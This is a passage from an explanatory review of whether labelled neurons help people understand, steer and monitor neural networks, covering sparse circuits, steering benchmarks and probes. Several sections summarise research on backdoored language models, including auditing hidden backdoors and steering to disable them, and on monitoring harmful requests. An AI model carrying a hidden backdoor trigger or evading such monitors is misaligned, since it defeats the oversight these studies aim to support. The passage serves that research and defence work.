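Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs in order to write. Sun and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3 8B a layer with both named and unnamed units. To stop the model from relying on the unnamed units for the named concepts, they trained a classifier to detect those concepts in the unnamed units, and trained the units to make it fail.

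The extra training gave much better control over the output. On encyclopedia text in 14 categories, turning up a category's unit produced text in that category 76% of the time with the extra training and 21% without it. The named units recognised a text's category with about 99% accuracy in both versions. Their names therefore correctly described what made them fire, but without the extra training they were a poor guide to how the units affected the output.

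Sun and colleagues added their named units to a finished model, but Guide Labs has since trained one of about the same size with named concepts from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and that any token it generates can be traced to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that a model of useful size can have a concept layer, but measuring how the layer affects performance would take a comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power.

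In *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a language model learns its own concept units at several layers instead of taking them from a list. This avoids having to write the list, but someone then has to work out what the units mean.

### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, also without assigning any names. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which encourages the model to keep each concept in one place.

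The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small elements) and 9 connections. One neuron fires on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

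Gao and colleagues used a circuit for lists in square brackets to predict a mistake. The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a list inside another list with two. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If, for example, each opening bracket counts as 1 and the model needs an average above 0.15 to write two closing brackets, then two opening brackets among 10 tokens are enough, because they average 0.2. Among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, so the model should get long nested lists wrong. The researchers confirmed that it does, and that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the prediction was about inputs they hadn't yet tried.

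Some small circuits deserve less trust than this. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the main experiment on simple stories and also found smaller circuits in most cases. The researcher then tested a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

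Some nodes also changed meaning when the rest of the model was removed. One detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. The researcher attributes this to the search rather than the sparse training, and replaced the removed values with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used the average. This objection does not apply to the bracket prediction, because Gao and colleagues checked it on the complete model.

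*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

### What it costs and who chooses

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. Even in readable models, each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day to understand, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

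Another option, which takes less compute, is to use sparse models to study dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the dense model was more likely to produce. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) avoids training a sparse model by rewriting a trained dense model's weights in sparse form. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that some design changes can make neurons more readable without such a large penalty.

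Recording the concepts is the most laborious part of building a concept bottleneck. The bird dataset needs a value for 112 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million values. For the encyclopedia text, Sun and colleagues calculated that asking a language model about every concept in every document would take about 267 million queries, so they used a scoring model that needs less computation. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, also use language models to save expert labour, but they estimate how reliable each label is and take this into account during training. Without such a check, units learn the labeller's mistakes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that concept labels made with CLIP are only as reliable as CLIP.

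The people who prepare the training data decide what a unit's name means. Koh and colleagues found the bird records noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they labelled all crows that way. The unit for black wings therefore learned something closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings", so its name is wrong for a crow whose wings aren't black.

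Radiologists already grade arthritis by features such as joint narrowing and bone spurs, so they can supply a good list of concepts for that task. For customer reviews, ChatGPT chose the concepts, and for most of what a chatbot does, no agreed list exists. The choice of concepts limits which mistakes a user can correct. If an X-ray network relies on one hospital's markings, as in Yan and colleagues' example, a radiologist will find no unit for the markings that could be set to zero, and the markings may still raise the grade through the unit called "bone spurs".

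## From labelled neurons to an understood network

The simplified concept bottleneck graded arthritis from two values, joint narrowing and bone spurs, so anyone who knew the values and their weights could work out the grade with a pocket calculator. In a large network, neurons feed into other neurons through dozens of layers, so even faithful labels don't explain an answer by themselves. On their Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024, Anthropic researchers listed the main obstacles to reading networks, followed by the "final challenge" of understanding the network. They expected partial progress on the obstacles to make this challenge easier too.

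### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502 processor, a complicated system of simple parts that engineers fully understand. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram, a record of what every part was doing, and the ability to break any part.

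Jonas and Kording broke the chip's transistors one at a time, by holding each one on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of three games. Breaking any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while breaking any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But 186 transistors each stopped only one game, so a researcher might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, and a transistor's importance to one game is unlikely to predict which other games depend on it.

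The researchers also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a neuroscientist might test a brain cell's response to light. A few transistors followed brightness closely, but none of the five they give as examples was directly involved in setting it. Other methods did find real structure. For example, a search for patterns shared across all the transistors recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

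None of this came close to what an engineering student learns about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs the operation and stores the result. That explanation is about modules made of many transistors, such as the unit that does arithmetic, and hardly involves individual transistors. Jonas and Kording think they would have got further if they had known that processors contain adders and had looked for one, or if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran.

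The researchers already knew exactly how a transistor's output depends on its input, and this knowledge, along with the wiring diagram, was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Anyone with a neural network's weights can likewise calculate what it will do. Labels are useful only if they let people predict what the network will do without doing the whole calculation.

The analogy fails in an important way because the chip doesn't contain the games. They are programs stored in separate memory, so "Donkey Kong" could never have been the right label for a transistor. A trained network's weights do contain what it has learned, so "snow" can be the right label for one of its neurons. The experiment also used only the first ten seconds of three games. Researchers can test a neuron on hundreds of thousands of inputs, which makes it much easier to rule out a label like "Donkey Kong".

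In other ways, the chip was the easier case, because it is small and people designed it in modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know whether the brain has a similar hierarchy of modules. We don't know whether large neural networks have one either. If they don't, there may be no short explanation of the whole network that we could build from labels.

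### How many neurons there are to follow

A network would be much easier to read if only a few neurons mattered at a time. Tigges and colleagues tested whether this is true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each layer are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

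This result somewhat overstates how easy the model is to read, because the model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which the researchers left untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that the test kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, once the shared expert is included. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. The average loss can also be small when particular abilities are badly damaged. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning, which suggests that removing weak activations harmed it more than the average shows.

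inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
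| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 MLP neurons and needs 37.9% of them, or about 14,000, on each token. The largest has about 1.3 million and needs 21.5%, or about 280,000. Although the largest model needs a smaller share of its neurons, a person trying to understand it has about 20 times as many to interpret for each token. In Gemma 3, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the number of neurons needed by about 4.5 on average.

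If a person could read and understand a neuron's label in two seconds, reading 286,000 labels would take about 159 hours. That is nearly four 40-hour weeks for a single token, not counting time to think about how the neurons affect one another.

That calculation probably overstates the work needed in most cases. The test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, and a method that chose neurons by their effect on the output might need fewer. The 286,000 neurons also support every aspect of predicting the token, including spelling, grammar and style. Someone who only wants to know why the model named the wrong city could ignore most of them.

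Neurons in mixture-of-experts models often look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on only a few different tokens, but some of this selectivity may come from the router. Suppose a neuron fires on any number, and the router sends its expert only tokens that are years. The neuron will seem to detect years, although the router is what separates years from other numbers. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering program, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it is sorting.

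### How neurons form circuits

Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as identifying a model's interpretable parts and then describing the circuits they form. Labels help mainly with the first step, and a small example shows how much they can leave out.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 when a text mentions Texas, and another has an activation of 2 when the text asks for a capital. Both feed into a third neuron, which promotes the word "Austin":

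Austin = ReLU(Texas + capital − threshold)

The table shows the third neuron's activation for two possible thresholds.

| What the text contains | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas only | 0 | 2 |
| A question about a capital only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 4 |

With a threshold of 4, the third neuron fires only when someone asks for the capital of Texas. With a threshold of 1, it also fires when someone asks for the capital of France, and wrongly promotes "Austin". The labels "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" fit both networks, so a reader can't tell from the labels alone which network works correctly.

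With a more detailed label for the third neuron, a reader could tell the two networks apart. Such a label is practical for two inputs, but 20 inputs that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, and a real neuron can have thousands of inputs. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of neurons. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, while 286,000 form about 41 billion. Most of these pairs don't interact in any important way, but someone has to find the ones that do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary trained network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

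In November 2025, researchers at Transluce showed that this search can produce small circuits made of ordinary neurons. Arora and colleagues used gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a particular choice. In its simplest form, the method multiplies a neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in it. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". If a neuron's activation is 4, and raising it slightly increases the lead of "are" over "is" by half as much, then

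attribution = 4 × 0.5 = 2

A computer can calculate this estimate for every neuron at once, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. But the estimate assumes that the neuron's effect stays proportional from 4 down to 0, which may be wrong if later neurons compensate. Researchers therefore need to check a circuit by changing its neurons and observing the output.

Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control how the model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. At two seconds per label, a person could read those neurons' labels in just over three minutes. So scale is a much smaller problem for someone with a narrow question than for someone who wants to follow everything the model does.

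Reading a circuit still requires more accurate labels than reading a single neuron does. If each label has a 90% chance of being right, a circuit of 100 neurons has ten wrong labels on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A few errors may not matter if many neurons do similar jobs, as they often do in language models. But the reader doesn't know which labels are wrong, and an error at a step that everything else depends on could make the whole explanation wrong.

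It is also unclear where a circuit ends. A stricter cut-off for including neurons might leave 50 and a looser one 500, and both sets might control the same behaviour reasonably well. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that where circuits begin and end is one of the main things researchers are confused about. Until they agree on how to set these boundaries, two people could draw different circuits for the same behaviour and both have evidence for them.

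Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, with a known rule and two possible answers. A model that writes a program or decides whether to refuse a request may use many circuits that share neurons and affect one another.

### Letting AI agents do the reading

AI agents can read millions of labels, which is more than a person can. Agents wrote and tested the neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues, and Cammarata proposes having agents run large-scale experiments to study networks. An agent could trace the neurons behind an answer, read their labels, switch some off and write a one-page report.

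Some evidence suggests that this can work. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training. This narrowed the search to what had changed, and it helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the models. One kind was a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. But the method needs an earlier version of the model without the hidden behaviour, and there may not be one if the behaviour developed during the original training.

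Agents would largely solve the problem of reading time, but the person would then have to trust the agent's report. The report is in effect a label for the whole network and, like a neuron's label, it can be too broad or too narrow. It may also leave out something that the agent didn't recognise as important. If the agent is based on a model similar to the network it studies, the two might share blind spots.

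Some reports are much easier to check than to write. If an agent reports that a model graded an X-ray as severe because of a hospital's markings, a radiologist can cover the markings and run the model again, without knowing how many neurons the agent examined. For claims like this, agents usefully replace a very long reading task with a short experiment.

Claims that something is absent are much harder to check. No single experiment can confirm a claim in the report that the model has no hidden dangerous behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on one input in a billion, a test of a million random inputs would miss it 99.9% of the time. The person would have to trust that the agent searched thoroughly, which may be about as hard to judge as the original model.

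The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to solve this problem without relying on a person to interpret the network. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC hopes to detect structure in a model as it forms during training, and use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. In principle, such an estimate could reveal a failure that had never appeared in testing. This is still a hope, and Winer's account is a personal view of ARC's work. If ARC succeeded, people might have good reason to trust a network without finding it any more intuitive, because they would have a reliable estimate of its failure rate but no explanation they could follow.

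### How researchers reacted to Cammarata's essay

The disagreement over Cammarata's essay is partly about how much understanding labels provide. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay, and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Landymore attributes the excitement to the hope that people who understand how models think could find out why AI agents go rogue and stop them, but achieving this would take much more than readable neurons.

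Several interpretability researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments from an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and thought it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thought the claim used the word "readable" too loosely.

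These comments came about three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their technical paper. After the paper's tests, "hunch" is a less fair description of the claims about single neurons. The tests do much less to answer Potts's other objection, because someone who can predict when a neuron fires may still not know how thousands of neurons produce a decision.

In the strongest criticism of the essay, ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models. This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because someone could know the main job of most neurons and still understand very little of what they calculate together. Researchers have no agreed unit for counting inner workings, so Hilton's figure is best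 read as a judgement that very little of the work is done. The small number of behaviours with well-understood circuits supports that judgement.

Cammarata doesn't claim to have finished the work either, describing the essay as a "working hypothesis" and warning against relying on any single score for how clean a network is. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far, that the findings were not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

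Cammarata makes a stronger claim about the redesigned image network, whose last layer is almost entirely readable, calling it the first non-trivial network "I feel I mostly understand". This is the closest any of the evidence comes to showing that labels add up to an understanding of a whole network, but it rests on one expert's impression after months of study.

Jonas and Kording discuss a stricter standard, under which someone understands part of a system if they can describe it accurately enough to build a working replacement. Tigges and colleagues applied a similar standard to single neurons in their simulation test. To test whether they understand the whole network, researchers could replace all its neurons with simulated ones at once. This would be a much harder test, because each layer would receive the errors of the layers before it.

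## Labelled concepts as controls

People can use a control without understanding the machine behind it. So even if nobody can understand a large network as a whole, a few well-labelled units might give people a good way to change its output, as the sentiment neuron did for the tone of a review.

### A control for boldness

Carter and Nielsen (2017) made an early argument for such controls in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They propose that an interface built on a model's internal concepts can give people new things to think with. Their main example is a font design tool.

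A picture of one character in this tool is 64 pixels wide and 64 high, so describing it takes 4,096 numbers. The model behind the tool learned from more than 50,000 fonts to produce the whole picture from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. None of the 40 has a name. To make a control for boldness, the tool takes some bold fonts and some that aren't bold, and calculates

**b** = average latent variables of the bold fonts − average latent variables of the others

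Adding a little of **b** to any font's latent variables makes that font bolder, and adding more makes it bolder still. Users can build other controls in the same way, for example by dragging five to ten fonts with serifs (small strokes at the ends of letters) into one box and five to ten without into another.

"Bold" is therefore a direction rather than a neuron. The user first names a concept and the program then finds a direction for it, so nobody has to guess what an existing unit means.

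As the control thickens a capital A, it also moves the bar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the letter legible, because thickening every stroke equally would soon fill in the enclosed space at the top. Professional designers make the same adjustments, which a beginner wouldn't think of. Nobody programmed this rule into the model, and people who play with the control can learn it by watching.

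Carter and Nielsen want computers to supply operations that become part of how people think, as experienced Photoshop users think of applying the "clone stamp" to a layer. They contrast this with handing a problem to a computer and waiting for the answer. Such operations needn't be easy at first. Physicists found Feynman diagrams baffling in 1948 and later found them more powerful than the familiar algebra. On this view, a network could become intuitive through practice, and a beginner may learn little from a control they understand at once.

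At strong settings, the font tool makes the edges of letters rough and their serifs start to disappear. Designers use different rules to embolden fonts with and without serifs, so there is no particular reason to expect one direction to suit both. A direction can also change more than its name suggests. In some models of faces, adding a "smile" vector makes people look more feminine as well as happier, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs.

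The essay makes a good case, through demonstrations, that such controls are possible. It includes no tests with users, so it leaves open whether people do better work with them.

### Painting with units

The font tool builds its controls from examples. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for controls among a network's existing units. They studied generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real photographs. Their method for trees was as follows:

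1. Generate pictures and have another model mark the pixels that show trees.
2. Measure how well each unit's active region matches the trees, using IoU.
3. Starting with the best matches, search for a set of units that together have a large effect on trees.
4. Set these units to zero to remove trees, or to a fixed high value at a chosen position to add one.

The effect in the third step is the average area of trees with the units switched on, minus the average area with them switched off. If trees cover 30% of the chosen positions with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 25 percentage points. The researchers also adjust for how common each kind of object is. The search is necessary because a unit can match trees closely without producing them, and because most objects depend on several units. In a generator of dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts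 of tables. The labels narrowed the search, but the researchers chose the units for the control by their measured effects.

GANPaint, a painting tool based on this work, hides all these steps. The user chooses "tree" and brushes over part of a picture, and the program switches on the tree units at those positions. If the scene allows it, a tree that fits its surroundings appears.

In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Switching off the units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller and sparser but rarely removed them all. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what makes a room a conference room or a bedroom.

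Adding objects had limits too. The researchers switched on 20 door units at single positions in pictures of churches. This could produce a door of suitable size, angle and style on a building, but it produced none in the sky or on a tree. They made the same change each time, but it affected later layers more when the position was on a building. They couldn't explain how the later layers suppress the door elsewhere.

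This may help beginners, because it makes the picture hard to spoil. But users can't tell from the label "door" that the control depends on the surrounding image, and an artist can't use it to put a door in the sky. Carter and Nielsen discuss a similar worry, that interfaces which keep people within the range of natural images will produce clichés. They think this matters less for everyday craft than for work that tries to break the existing rules.

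The clearest numbers come from a different use of the units, switching off those that cause visible flaws in generated pictures. A person could find 20 such units in a layer in about ten minutes by looking through the pictures that most strongly activated each unit. The table shows the results of switching them off. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real photographs, and lower is better.

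| Units switched off | FID | How often people found the result more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 units linked to flaws | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

People had chosen these units by eye, and switching them off had the intended effect. The comparison with random units rules out that removing any 20 would have helped. However, the FID test used pictures that strongly activated the flawed units, so a typical picture would probably improve less.

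### Turning concepts up in a language model

The same idea in language models is called steering. If **h** is the residual stream at some layer and **w** is the direction for a concept, then steering replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + α**w**

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The direction can be a neuron's output vector, an entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or the difference between two averages, as in the font tool. Researchers can also train a direction to produce the behaviour they want.

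The most famous demonstration is Golden Gate Claude. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder entry in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public use a version with this entry turned up. When people asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

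The label correctly predicted what the model would talk about, but the model also brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, which would make it a poor assistant. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* expresses the hope that adjusting such features might one day change a model's behaviour "in a very precise way". The control in Golden Gate Claude was strong but far from precise.

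Changing a single neuron can also change what a model says it is. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" With one neuron turned up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." It claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%.

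The pushes were very large. The added vector was initially 1.25 times as long as a typical vector in the residual stream, and the researchers reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the other prompts in the same batch were different. The library also used just one question. A person can look up how a push changed the answer to that question, but can't conclude that the neuron is a dependable control for the concept of smallpox.

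Benson's map in *These neurons control territorial claims* lets users choose one of 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B and see how turning it up or down changes which country the model says owns various territories. Benson chose the prompts to make each neuron's influence visible, so the map is good for exploring what steering can do, but it doesn't show how often steering would work on a new question.

### Steering compared with asking

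Instead of using a control, people can ask a language model for what they want. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches, along with fine-tuning, on 500 concepts in *AxBench*. They used two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested the steering methods at two layers of each.

For every concept, the models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered them towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

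score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets a final score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, so is the final score. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score zero if it ignored the question.

The table gives average results for several methods. The detection column shows how well each method recognised texts that contain the concept, measured by AUC as in INVERT.

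| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
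| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models best, and autoencoder entries did far worse. The font tool's method, which takes the difference between averages, did somewhat better than the autoencoders but still much worse than prompting. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders hardly improved. Newer models generally follow instructions better than these two, so prompting has probably become harder to beat.

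The steering methods even had some help in the comparison, because the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half. Someone using a labelled control would have to find that strength by trial and error, which an intuitive tool is supposed to make unnecessary.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be a poor control for it. The same can be true of neurons whose input and output labels differ.

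AxBench may still underrate autoencoders. Its concepts came from automatic labels for autoencoder entries, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. An entry that works well as a control could therefore score badly because its label is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the entries, and came close to LoRA's result on AxBench. Better labels thus seem to make autoencoders much better controls, although LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

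### Recognising a concept

Named units could also help people monitor a network, for example by raising an alarm when a "weapons" unit fires. The usual competitor is a linear probe. It calculates a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−**h**·**w**))

A computer fits the weights **w** to texts that people or other models have labelled. Nobody needs to know what any individual unit means.

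In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes did better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team described a wider shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly.

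AxBench supports the same conclusion. Probes reached an AUC of 0.940, compared with 0.695 for autoencoder entries chosen by label. Choosing entries with the help of labelled examples raised the figure to 0.917, which means that many entries were useful detectors once someone had found them. However, the test wasn't very demanding. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, even though the test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues attribute this high score to regularities in text written by language models.

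Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of misuse. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used instead. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions, and the words they promote according to the J-lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

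This is some of the best evidence that labels for neurons have a practical use, because the labels replaced training data. But the advantage may not last long in practice, because language models can write training data for very little money. In AxBench, a model wrote the examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. Labelled neurons are most useful when a model's examples would be unrealistic, or when someone needs a detector before they have time to collect examples.

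Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer about as well as trained methods, which is impressive because nobody trained the neurons' output vectors for steering. Still, trained methods are a lower standard than prompting, because prompting beat every trained steering vector in AxBench.

Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, ran the J-lens backwards on Qwen3-1.7B to turn a few words related to a concept directly into a steering vector for controlling the model. The vectors worked well for simple behaviour such as writing in capital letters, but were unreliable and tended to cause hallucinations for complex behaviour that a few words can't capture.

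### What else changes

Side effects are hard to avoid because concepts overlap. Suppose a second concept has the direction **u**, and both directions have a length of 1. Adding α**w** changes the amount of the second concept by

α(**w** · **u**)

If the directions for "smile" and "feminine" have a dot product of 0.3, a push of 10 towards "smile" also adds 3 towards "feminine". Reducing the push to 2 cuts the side effect to 0.6 but also weakens the smile. A better direction for "smile" might overlap less with "feminine", but the user would first have to notice the side effect.

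In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as the researchers increased the strength of each steering method. In the earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the intended concept less visible. In a more extreme case, Hewitt's specially trained vector performed different tasks at different strengths, so its label would have to change as the user increased the strength. This is a good reason to test a control at every strength people will use.

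In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off backdoors in 16 language models. They found that multiple-choice questions, a common test, can miss how much steering harms a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph. None of their steering attempts switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking at least one of them.

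### When words are enough

Most people who want a language model to write more formally can ask it to, without searching a list of neurons or choosing which layer to change and how strongly. A request can also include conditions, such as "be formal with customers but not with colleagues", whereas a fixed change to a neuron's activation pushes every sentence in the same direction.

Controls have advantages where words are imprecise. It is easier to brush over the place where a tree should go than to describe its outline, and easier to slide a font towards bold than to ask for 12% more weight. Carter and Nielsen's case is still a good one for pictures and fonts, even though many image generators now accept written requests. However, a program could offer the same brush or slider and make the change by some method other than adjusting a neuron.

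Steering can also help with problems that a request may not solve. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematical performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck repeating itself, by editing its weights without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering along a direction for repetition, with a strength that depends on the model's current activations. The direction has a clear meaning, but it came from comparing short texts with and without repetition, and an AI system rather than a person found and used it.

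Developers may also want a control that users can't override with a clever prompt. Prompts are vulnerable to jailbreaks, and an operator can apply steering without adding anything to the conversation. Choosing which control to apply is harder. In the backdoor experiments, a direction built from the trigger worked best, but someone who suspected a backdoor wouldn't normally know its trigger.

Choi and colleagues built an interface that lets people use ordinary language to search for neuron descriptions and steer the model. This makes the controls much easier to find. But users could type the same request in a prompt, so changing the neurons helps only if it does something the prompt would not.

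## Whether labels help people predict and trust a network

People who never adjust a neuron may still want labels to know what a network will do and when to rely on it. Labels could make people feel that they understand the network, help them predict its behavior correctly, or lead them to trust it only when it is reliable. Any of these outcomes can occur without the others, so researchers have to measure each separately.

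### Measuring understanding, prediction and trust

Researchers measure the feeling of understanding by asking people how confident they are or how much sense an explanation makes to them. They measure predictive accuracy by comparing people's guesses with the network's actual output.

Trust is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt, and reliance as a willingness to depend on a system. Researchers can observe reliance in what people do. One measure, weight of advice, compares a person's estimates before and after seeing the network's estimate:

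weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |network's estimate − first estimate|

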